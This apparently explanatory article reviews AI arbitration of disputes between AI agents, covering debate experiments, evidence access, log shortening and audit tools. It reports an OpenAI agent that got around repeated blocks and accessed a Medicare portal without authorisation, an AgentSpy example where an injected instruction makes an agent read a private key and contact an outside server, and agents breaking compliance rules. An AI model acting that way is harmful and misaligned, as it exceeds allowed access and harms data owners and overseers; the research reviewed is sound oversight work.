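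Letting the parties check the summaries is useful because a model that misreads an exhibit may carry the mistake into everything that follows. But the parties never see the model's analysis of the issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. If the model wrongly concludes that the waiver covered only 25 rooms, the travel firm first learns of the error from the final award. The arbitrator can then correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

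So the human arbitrator is the only person who can catch a mistake in the reasoning. Reading the draft award before forming a view of the case could make mistakes harder to catch. The association could test this by giving some arbitrators a draft with a planted error and measuring how often they find it.

### Keeping a record of the terms

In a separate project, the association launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger and other firms. The protocol is an open standard for recording the legal terms of transactions between agents. Cejvan (2026) reproduces the announcement. According to the protocol's website, the main payment and shopping protocols for agents leave dispute resolution to others.

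The protocol lets an agent find the terms before it buys, and it links a hash of those terms to the payment. In the hotel dispute, both companies could prove which cancellation terms applied when the firm booked. If the hotel later added a fee to 15 reservations, its new terms would not match the hash.

The protocol would not settle whether the hotel's agent later waived the fee or had permission to do so. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority. The protocol helps with only one piece of evidence, but that evidence is important because the hotel would otherwise control the only full record of the terms.

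### What courts and legislatures allow

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim against a health authority. According to Gowling WLG, the authorities in the analysis were three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed, and a labour tribunal decision that did not support the point.

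Mondaq reports that the judge considered the nature of the breach, its effect on the award, and whether it had damaged the integrity of the proceedings. The invented authorities were central to the award's reasoning. The judge relied on the principle that whoever decides a case must be the one who hears it. According to extracts translated by Barry Sookman (2026), an arbitrator may use a language model as a tool, but breaches this principle by letting it effectively decide the case and write the reasons. The judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

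The objection rests largely on the parties' agreement, which entitled them to a decision by the particular person they had chosen. The objection would probably be weaker if two companies had knowingly chosen a model, but the Quebec court did not have to decide such a case.

California has gone further with a bill that became law on 30 September 2026 and, as an ordinary statute, should take effect in January 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), it bars arbitrators from delegating any part of the decision-making process to generative AI, and from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties.

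The association opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The law firm Reed Smith concluded that an earlier version would prevent arbitrations based in California from using the association's AI Arbitrator. The association maintains that a person decides every case. Courts may have to determine whether that is still true when a model analyses the issues and writes the first draft.

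In California, the disclosure rule gives a practical advantage to models that only read the file. An arbitrator can use a model to summarise the message thread without going outside the record. If the arbitrator uses the model to search the booking database, they may have to tell both companies before relying on the results.

Stone's panels for small disputes have no human member, so their legal position is even less certain. A model that serves as the arbitrator has not delegated anything, but a court might refuse to treat it as an arbitrator. Stone warns companies not to present compliance with the protocol as a guarantee that a court will compel arbitration. These limits matter much less when a company uses a model to check whether its own agent followed instructions, because the company doesn't need a court to enforce the result.

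## Do opposing advocates improve the verdict when the evidence stays the same?

Parties can help a file-reading model by adding evidence, as when the hotel files the third message in the thread. They can also argue about evidence the model already has. Suppose the hotel's log is in the file, and the travel firm's advocate points out that the hotel's agent opened all 40 reservations just before it wrote "free cancellation confirmed". The advocate has given the model a reason to read the log in a certain way without adding any new facts.

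An investigating model might find the third message without any help from the companies, so we need to know what argument contributes by itself. To measure that, an experimenter has to give the same file to a judge with advocates and a judge without them. The experimenter should also match the number of model calls, because a judge might improve just as much if it answered several times. As a further control, Elasky and Nakasako include runs in their experiments on coding and visual puzzles where the judge sees the debaters' proposed solutions without the speeches.

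### A hearing on a fixed file

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared three procedures on 300 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, all three procedures received the same short passages, usually eight, and could not search for more. Some passages contained the fact-checkers' evidence and the rest came from other claims. The correct answer was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45.

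The single judge read the packet once. The vote ran the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority answer. In the hearing, an advocate and a challenger each picked out quotations and stated whether they supported or refuted the claim. A program checked that the quotations were in the packet. An auditor then read them without knowing who proposed them or what they were supposed to prove. If the auditor read a quotation the same way as its proposer, the program normally accepted it. The accepted quotations determined the verdict, and if there were none, the hearing abstained.

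These are the results with the same 9-billion-parameter model in every role. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| | Single judge | Vote of five | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 300 | 186 | 196 | 164 |
| Answers other than "not enough information" | 203 | 212 | 166 |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Model calls per claim | 1.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
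| Tokens per claim | 3,754 | 18,678 | 17,244 |

The hearing made more than three times as many calls as the single judge and got 22 fewer claims right. When it reached a verdict, it was about as reliable as the single judge. But it abstained on 132 claims. Abstaining was the right answer for only 34 of those, while the single judge answered 63 of the 132 correctly.

Some of these abstentions came from the hearing's own rules. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the packet gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. Three of the four models tested as single judges refuted the claim, but all six versions of the hearing abstained. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues describe, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed with them, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not name a period. The hearing also almost never answered "conflicting evidence",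 so there were up to 45 claims it could not label correctly. The result therefore partly reflects the design of this particular hearing.

An adjudicator that abstained this often would decide many disputes by the burden of proof. In the hotel case, the travel firm would lose its defence whenever the hearing ended without agreement on what the message meant.

The hearing did better as a second opinion. When the researchers kept the single judge's answer unless the hearing reached a verdict, the number of correct answers rose to 195, one fewer than with the vote. This used about 21,000 tokens per claim. The hearing corrected 16 of the judge's wrong answers and replaced 7 correct ones with wrong ones.

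Both gains are small compared with the noise. Between the single judge and the vote, the verdicts on 8% of the claims changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although only the order of the passages differed. An operator should probably show a judge each file in more than one order, whether or not it uses advocates.

The choice of advocates made little difference. Changing the size of the model that proposed the quotations changed whether 8–10% of claims were judged correctly, about as many as reordering did. Changing the size of the auditor affected about twice as many. Using a model that got only 99 claims right as a single judge as the challenger did not visibly worsen the results.

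Checking the quotations did not guarantee that they were relevant. In a separate test, the researchers removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages from other claims. The hearing still reached a verdict on 38 claims and the single judge on 43. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The hearing refuted it because an unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365.

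The proposers in this study did not answer each other, and neither had to defend a fixed side, so the study is better evidence about dividing the work into roles than about an exchange between opponents. The models were also small and ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

### More discussion of the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested models that do respond to each other. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each judged whether some evidence supported a claim, then read the others' arguments and could revise its opinion. A fixed rule, mainly a majority vote, turned the final opinions into a verdict.

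Across six datasets with 1,950 examples in total, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 percentage points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. The panel was reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one, and the other three differences could be due to chance. The gains may not come from the debate, because the single judge ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model on three of the datasets, the panel did slightly worse on all three, including the one where it had beaten the single judge by 8.5 points.

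Ji found that debate mostly made the panel stricter or more lenient rather than bringing out new inferences. The arguments in the second round were usually close in meaning to those in the first. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel accepted 76% of the well-supported claims, compared with 58% for the single judge, and was about as good at rejecting the others. On another dataset, it rejected more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. Such a shift helps only if the single judge was too strict or too lenient.

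The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards its own side. On scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73% to 81% depending on the speaking order. But in the experiments with students, the last speaker had more influence. An operator can detect either effect by repeating the hearing with the order reversed.

The copies also made many of the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.86 between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's. Ji then rewrote the instructions for the roles in seven ways, but 49 of 120 test examples came out wrong under the original and every new version.

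Advocates may have more to contribute on legal questions, since the answer often depends on how to interpret a text that everyone can see. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,250 yes-or-no questions, four fifths of them legal. In the simplest version, the model answered in one call. In the courtroom version, a plaintiff argued for "yes", a defendant argued for "no", the plaintiff replied, and a judge decided, which took four calls.

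The courtroom version and the single call scored about the same overall, as did two other forms of group discussion. The discussions changed the answers to roughly 7.5–10% of the questions. When the courtroom version disagreed with the single call, it was right 47% of the time.

One of its successes concerned whether a privacy policy covered location data from WiFi. The policy's definition included any information about a device's geographical position and gave GPS as an example. The single call answered "no" because the policy did not mention WiFi. The plaintiff argued that the definition did not depend on how the position was obtained, and the judge correctly agreed. Whether "free cancellation confirmed" covers all 40 rooms is a similar question, and advocates could plausibly help with it.

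The courtroom version may also have made the judge more likely to answer "yes". Wrong "no" answers made up 82% of the single call's mistakes but 66% of the courtroom's. The plaintiff, who always argued for "yes", spoke twice and the defendant once, which might explain some of this change. Still, a company that can afford to run both versions could have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ.

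*The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) used contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Adding a judge to two debating advocates improved accuracy in all three set-ups where the same model played every role. This supports having a judge, but because the comparison was with advocates who had no judge, it doesn't show whether a judge needs advocates.

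### A staged hearing of a whole case

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, which uses 100 real Chinese civil cases. In the direct version, a model wrote a judgment from the facts of the case. In the staged version, models acting as plaintiff and defendant presented their claims, examined the evidence and argued about it, while the judge identified the disputed issues and asked questions. Kimi-K2.5 scored each judgment against the real court's.

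The staged hearing raised the average score with all three judge models, from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi-K2.5, from 4.68 to 5.03 with DeepSeek and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. The most consistent improvement was in working out who was liable for what. This makes sense because a judge can easily lose track of an issue in a case with several claims, and a staged hearing addresses the issues one at a time. The fact-checking experiments used mostly single claims, so there was little for a hearing to organise.

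But the hearing also gave the judge more material, including the parties' filings, their evidence and a search tool for statutes. When Chen and colleagues removed the statute search in a subset of 30 cases, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.09, a larger difference than the hearing had made with any of the three judges. Changing the order of the evidence lowered the score just as much, and a stronger advocate on one side could lower it by roughly the same amount. The direct judge also could not answer more than once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the argument.

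A fairer test would give the direct judge the same filings and statutes and ask it to list the disputed issues before deciding. If it then matched the staged hearing, the benefit would come from organising the case rather than from having opposing advocates.

### Ruling against evidence the judge has listed

An advocate can help a judge who has overlooked something. But *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found that model judges often give one-sided verdicts even though they have noticed the evidence on the other side.

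Xu used 150 claims that the dataset labelled as having conflicting evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three models read both parts and judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

The judges had instructions to answer "conflicting" in such cases, along with three worked examples. Four newer models, each judging alone, still gave one-sided answers to between 21% and 48% of the claims. With a neutral prompt that only listed the possible answers, the figure was about 60% or higher.

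Xu then made each judge list the evidence for and against the claim before deciding. Three of the four judges gave fewer one-sided verdicts, but they also sometimes called evidence conflicting when it was not. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts, 18 of them after listing evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts. These lists typically included two items for the other side.

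An advocate who only pointed out those items would have told the judge nothing new. An advocate who explained why they should change the result might have helped more, but Xu did not test that.

In a dispute, a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence may be right, because a judge often has to weigh the evidence and decide who wins. But a judge might wrongly pick a winner when the evidence is too evenly balanced to prove anything. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

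Adding more judges did not solve the problem. In 13 of 27 one-sided verdicts by the panel, two members had outvoted a third who declined to take a side. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" block a verdict reduced one-sided answers on the conflicting claims from 19% to 10%, but it also reduced accuracy on the clear cases from 78% to 67%.

### What the judge gains from the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge the same and varied what it could see. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. When the judge saw only this careful-sounding reply, it found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

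Three judges assessed 1,100 claims. Without the source document, their balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7%, where guessing would get 50%. With the document, it was 77.5–79.5%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest did far better with the document than the most expensive did without it.

The gain of about 20 points is much larger than any reported gain from argument over fixed evidence. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a judge in a dispute usually lacks some of the records rather than all of them. But even skilful argument would not have exposed the assistant's mistake unless somebody quoted the passage.

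Kumar and colleagues also used 166 answers to measure the separate effects of giving a language-model judge the source, the question and a clear statement of the requirements. The source accounted for the whole increase in the share of errors the judge found. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. Showing the question didn't help the judge find errors or avoid false alarms. In the hotel dispute, the judge would therefore need both the records and a precise statement of what counts as a breach.

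The finding about errors is less certain than the 20-point gain because it depends on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the errors people had marked. On a larger sample from the same collection, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under lenient matching but did not raise it under strict matching. On news summaries, the source cut false alarms on correct sentences from 80% to 31%, but the judge found slightly fewer errors.

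An advocate could still be useful for finding the right part of a long file. When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each statement, about 11% of the text, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it saw everything. It also raised a few more false alarms. However, a party would choose the sentences that helped its case rather than those closest to the statement.

### Could a neutral AI magistrate replace the advocates?

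Much of the interest in AI advocates comes from research on how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. In the debates, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short, verified quotations. In the comparison, called consultancy, one person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

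The debates changed the evidence as well as the argument, because the judges saw only what the speakers quoted. In consultancies, where the judge heard only one speaker, in 52% of the mistakes the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a speaker defending the wrong answer, and an opponent could have supplied it. Single speakers quoted more text per round than pairs of debaters did, so the benefit probably came from having an opponent choose some of the quotations and challenge the other side's claims.

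In earlier experiments mentioned by Michael and colleagues, judges could skim the story, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Those debates were also shorter, and the judges could not ask questions. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers in Michael and colleagues' own study, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

They also considered a neutral AI magistrate that would investigate the case, as in inquisitorial procedure. They objected that a developer would first have to make the magistrate seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. If people reward a model for answers that sound right to them, it may learn to give convincing falsehoods. Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding a second model for exposing them.

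The objection is strong when nobody can check the answer, but it is much weaker for most questions about what an agent did. A developer can reward the investigating model for reaching the right verdict in simulated cases where the violation is known, much as Wang and colleagues used known outcomes to train their judge of computer tasks.

Debate also needs a trustworthy judge. The judges in the 2023 experiment were people, but if the judge is a model, its developer has to make it judge honestly, with or without advocates. In the fact-checking hearings, the result depended mainly on the auditor, whatever the proposers submitted.

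The objection is stronger for the search for evidence. An investigating model has to look for evidence against its own first explanation, and it may not do so in a real dispute even if it does in a simulation. An opponent has a reason to notice what the model left out, as the theory of advocates' incentives predicts. That seems a good reason to let the parties challenge the model's investigation, but not to eliminate it.

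Later work gives some support to the idea that debate can help without new evidence. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) describes experiments in which a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a coding, logic or maths problem was correct. These problems usually contain everything needed to check the solution, so a critic can add only argument. Debate improved the judge's score in five of eight pairings of models.

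In an earlier version of these experiments, debate did not help when the judge was already as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or when the judge summarised the criticism without engaging with it. A single opening speech from the critic worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

The critic could also agree with the solution, and the researchers accepted in the comments that their format was not truly adversarial. Their results therefore support using a capable critic more than they support using two opposing advocates. The hotel's advocate is unlikely to concede that the fee was waived, so an operator who uses a small, cheap judge might do better to add one written critique from a stronger model that neither company controls.

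## Who holds the records, and who can get them?

A critique from a stronger model can't help if the decisive record is missing from the file. An investigating model can inspect only records that somebody made, kept and gave it access to, and a party can file only what it holds or can force somebody else to produce.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, states this limit formally. Let *q*(*z*) be everything a judge can observe about a case *z*, and let *f*(*z*) be the correct verdict. Suppose two cases look the same to the judge but have different correct verdicts:

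$$q(z) = q(z') \quad \text{but} \quad f(z) \neq f(z')$$

However capable it is, a judge that relies only on *q* cannot be right about both cases. In the hotel dispute, the booking database would look the same whether the 15 fees had been there all along or the hotel had added them later. The change history would show which happened, but only the hotel has it.

### Who has what

Several companies usually hold the records of a single dispute. The *operator* is the company that runs an agent. In the hotel dispute, each company is the operator of its own agent and the other company's counterparty.

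| Holder | Records it may have | What it might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's instructions and trajectory, and the files it changed | Instructions that reveal a business strategy, or steps that look bad |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, its replies and its reasoning | The reasoning, and anything that belongs to other customers |
| Tool provider, such as the payment company | The requests it received, with times and results | Other people's transactions |
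| Counterparty | Its copy of the messages, its database and its own agent's log | Customers' personal data, pricing rules and damaging entries |

Some reasons for withholding a record are legitimate. The hotel agent's log may contain the lowest price the agent can accept, which the travel firm could exploit in later negotiations. The reservations contain the names of guests who have nothing to do with the dispute. But the hotel could also use either reason as an excuse to hide the change history. A judge can make this harder by asking for less, such as the terms and dates of the 40 reservations without the names.

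The operator may not have a full record of its own agent either. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues point out in *AgentSpy* (2026) that some model providers encrypt the model's reasoning before returning it, so the operator's log contains the agent's actions but no readable reasons for them.

A party also has to know whose agent it dealt with before it can ask for records. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking an agent's actions to a legally recognised person or company, much as a registry links a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only to authorised parties, for example when somebody takes legal action. The travel firm would then know whom to ask, but the link wouldn't make the other company keep its logs.

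### What a judge loses with a shortened record

A cooperative company may still hand over an incomplete record, because the software around agents often condenses it. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how much this matters. They used about 2,200 cases from four collections of recorded agent runs. Some cases asked whether an agent had behaved correctly or safely, and others asked which of two runs was better. Seven models judged each case from the whole record and from up to three shortened versions:

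- **Merged steps:** a single higher-level action replaced a block of two or more tool calls and their results.
- **Delegated work:** part of the run appeared as work handed to another agent, with the steps hidden.
- **Compacted history:** a marker replaced earlier events, but recent ones stayed, including the last tool call and its result.

The agent's conduct and the correct verdict were the same in every version. For each case *i*, let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the judge was right with the whole record and 0 otherwise, and let *c′<sub>i</sub>* be the same for the shortened record. The failure rate is the share of correct judgments that the judge lost:

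$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,(1 - c'_i)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

A judgment counts as a failure if the judge gives a wrong verdict or no usable verdict. The failure rate was 31.0% with merged steps, 30.9% with delegated work and 20.3% with compacted history. Compaction may have done less damage because it left the most recent evidence in place.

When Sheshanarayana and Goli put the missing events back, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost judgments. The figure was 87.9% for merged steps, 86.9% for delegated work and 79.8% for compacted history. Restoring the events also spoiled 5.2% of the judgments that had survived the shortening.

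But missing evidence doesn't explain every failure. In a follow-up with two of the models and two of the collections, the researchers tried three ways to recover lost judgments.

| What the judge received | Lost judgments recovered |
|---|---|
| The same shortened record again | 22.5–33.1% |
| The names of the hidden actions and tools, in order | 34.0–53.9% |
| The exact missing events | 73.6–82.5% |

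Simply asking again recovered a quarter to a third of the lost judgments, so some of the failures were probably just unstable answers. Many of the judges were also weak to begin with. On the largest collection, their balanced accuracy with the whole record was mostly between 51% and 66%, where guessing would get 50%. If a judge was right partly by luck, any change to the file may change its verdict.

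Suppose the hotel submits a log that lists its agent's tool calls but blacks out their contents to protect its pricing. Based on the middle row of the table, the judge would probably still get many cases wrong that it could have decided correctly with the full log.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Sheshanarayana and Goli also compared four ways of judging. The direct judge reads the record and answers. The evidence-checking judge first decides whether the visible evidence is sufficient and must abstain if it isn't. The requesting judge can ask once for one hidden part of the record and must then decide. The reviewing judge audits the evidence-checking judge's answer without any new evidence.

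This table divides the failures into wrong verdicts and missing ones, as percentages of the judgments that were correct with the whole record.

| Judge | Merged steps: wrong / missing | Delegated work: wrong / missing | Compacted history: wrong / missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8 / 0.7 | 16.5 / 0.8 | 13.2 / 0.9 |
| Evidence-checking | 10.6 / 24.0 | 10.4 / 23.6 | 10.9 / 7.8 |
| Requesting | 17.5 / 7.5 | 16.5 / 7.0 | 13.2 / 5.0 |
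| Reviewing | 9.4 / 39.9 | 9.2 / 41.0 | 11.6 / 19.1 |

The direct judge has the fewest failures, but almost all of them are wrong verdicts. The evidence-checking judge has more because it often abstains. In a dispute, abstaining may well be better, because the judge can then ask for the record or apply the burden of proof, whereas after a wrong verdict nobody has a reason to look further.

The direct judge's mistakes also tended to favour the agent. In the two collections where this could be measured, shortening the record turned 41.3% of its correct findings against an agent into clearances, but only 6.6% of its correct clearances into findings against the agent. A company whose agent broke a rule could therefore benefit from filing a condensed log, even if everything in the log is true.

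The reviewing judge corrected 8.7% of the first answers that were wrong or missing, but spoiled 28.5% of the correct ones. That fits the debate experiments, in which discussing the same evidence further added little.

Of the four judges, the requesting judge most resembles an investigating model, and its overall results are disappointing. It requested the hidden part in only 37.4% of cases and gave wrong verdicts about as often as the direct judge. Giving the judges the missing events corrected most failures, so the requesting judge probably often failed to identify that it needed them.

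The averages combine very different results from individual models, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, did better when it could request records, in all four collections and with all three kinds of shortening. In the largest collection, its failure rate with merged steps fell from 10.9% as a direct judge to 3.6%. The failure rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an older model, rose from 15.1% to 55.7% in another collection. These comparisons are rough because the judges did not start with the same set of correct judgments. Still, a developer should test whether a model requests records at the right moments before relying on it to do so.

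A real dispute would be harder in two ways. Every gap in the study's shortened records was visibly marked, but a company that trims a log may leave no sign of it. Every valid request in the study also succeeded, because no party had a reason to refuse.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

A company that wants a fuller record has to arrange for it before the agent starts. Agents usually run inside a *harness*, the software that gives them tools and passes messages between them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, which collects evidence from the harness instead of asking the agents what they did. It logs tool calls, access to records and messages between agents, and saves the state of the environment before and after the run. It hides the rules for finding violations from the agents and applies them only after the run ends.

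HarnessAudit also combines the records of all the agents into one timeline. This helps when several agents share a job, because one agent's log may record only that it passed a task to another. Suppose a clinic's coordinating agent asks another agent to check a prescription and gets back the patient's full history, which its role doesn't allow it to see. The combined timeline shows who sent the history and who received it.

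Liu and colleagues tested the system on 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In all ten combinations of model and harness, the agents scored lower on compliance for tools that open records than for ordinary tools. On average, more than half of the agents in a task broke at least one rule.

For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, HarnessAudit builds its timeline from session logs that those programs write, so the evidence is less independent than it may sound. An agent can't replace these logs with a flattering summary, but whoever operates the harness still controls the files. The timeline also has nothing smaller than a tool call, so if an agent runs a script, the timeline may contain the command and the output but none of the steps in between.

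AgentSpy records those steps. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual computer and logs network traffic and *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a server. The log covers every program the agent starts and any that those programs start in turn.

In an example constructed by Bühler and colleagues, a malicious instruction tells an agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The agent's trajectory contains one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private login key and connected to an outside server. Ordinary work produces similar gaps between the trajectory and the system calls. In one real run, a single action in the trajectory involved 35 connections to a database of academic references.

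The researchers tested AgentSpy with five kinds of malicious script. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It raised no alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. All four misses involved the same script, which added an attacker's address to the settings of a code project. The change was inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work, so it broke none of the general rules. The recording caused no significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition, the test could have detected only a large one.

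AgentSpy can show that a program opened a file, but it leaves out most of what happens to the file afterwards. It also can't show whether the owner had authorised the action, and it covers only the computer where the agent runs. If the travel firm used it, the log would show a connection to the hotel's server but not whether the hotel later changed 15 reservations. The travel firm would also hold the log, so the hotel might reasonably want an outsider to keep a copy.

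### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how much an injured party can depend on the operator. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

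OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. So the company had kept the record for weeks before anybody recognised what was in it. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability.

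The email arrived 83 days after the breach. Until then, the agency apparently didn't know there was anything to investigate, so it could not have filed a claim, and an investigating model would have had no reason to open the portal's logs. Delay can also destroy evidence. A server that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no record of the breach by September.

OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, had read parts of internal files, and had created a small test file. It said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered to provide supporting evidence. On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

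Outsiders still couldn't determine what the agent had done. As Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026), neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by 25 September. The prime minister said the agent had got around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. But archived copies of the website showed that the site's code pointed to an address that required no login, and some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything.

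The archived code can show that the address was open, but not what the agent sent to it. OpenAI says the agent created a test file, which suggests that it did more than follow a public link. But this is the operator's own account, and the best way to check it would be to compare the agent's log with the server's. OpenAI holds the agent's log, and the Australian government would hold the server's if it kept it.

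### What the law can force a company to hand over

Pre-trial discovery in a US lawsuit is probably the strongest general way to get another company's records. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party request electronic records from the other side, and Rule 45 lets it subpoena outsiders, who could include a model provider or a payment company. Rule 26 limits these demands to material that is relevant and proportionate to the case, and it allows a court to restrict who sees a trade secret. In the hotel dispute, a court could order the hotel to produce the change history but let only the travel firm's lawyers read the pricing rules.

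Discovery can't recover a log that no longer exists. Under Rule 37(e), a court can act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, if nothing can replace them. The court may presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The sceptical judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model is stricter, and holds any missing information against the party that could have provided it. A company that routinely deletes agent logs after 30 days, before anyone expects a lawsuit, may face no penalty.

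Incident-reporting duties can reveal a problem that the injured party doesn't know about. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the report goes to a regulator and contains the provider's account of what happened, and the injured party has no automatic right to the logs behind it. Chan and colleagues suggest building reporting systems that other people and agents could use too, so that reports wouldn't have to come from the operator.

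Individuals in the EU can also use Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation to request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, though the company can withhold data to protect other people's rights. A traveller could ask for their own booking record this way. Only individuals have this right, so a travel firm could not use it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further for people harmed by defective products, which now explicitly include software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account. If the defendant doesn't comply, the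 court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise, which gives the company that holds the logs a strong reason to produce them.

If a defective agent deleted somebody's family photos, the owner could seek the agent's logs from its manufacturer under the directive, which covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover the hotel dispute, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a disputed cancellation fee between two companies.

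EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, the directive's disclosure rules do not bind private companies there directly, but its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

Using an investigating model doesn't give a private dispute service any of these powers. If the hotel and the travel firm want the model to see the change history, their contract should state which logs each company must keep, for how long, and who can open them after a dispute begins. It should also cover records held by the payment company and the model providers, who did not sign the contract and may otherwise refuse to share them.

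## Which procedure is harder to manipulate?

Even if a contract gives the judge access to every log, each party can still try to influence the verdict. When the parties supply the evidence, they can leave out damaging documents, describe the dispute in loaded terms, or use a better advocate than the other side can afford. When the judge investigates, a party can falsify records, plant text where the judge will read it, or write a complaint that misdirects the search.

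Investigation is clearly harder to manipulate through selective filing. Sheshanarayana and Goli found that a condensed log can get a guilty agent cleared, but a model that can open the full log doesn't have this problem. The two procedures are much closer on the other weaknesses.

### The same conflict told from each side

Loaded framing is a danger because language models tend to side with whoever tells them the story. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT* with 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, readers had decided that the writer was not in the wrong. GPT-4o then retold the conflict from the other person's point of view. The models being tested judged the two versions separately, so a consistent judge would clear one narrator and blame the other.

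On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and Llama 3 8B in 68%.

Sycophancy may not explain all of this. The retold version may leave out or soften facts that put its narrator in the wrong, and a judge who hears nothing else might reasonably clear the narrator. A low figure doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model that blamed every narrator would score 0%.

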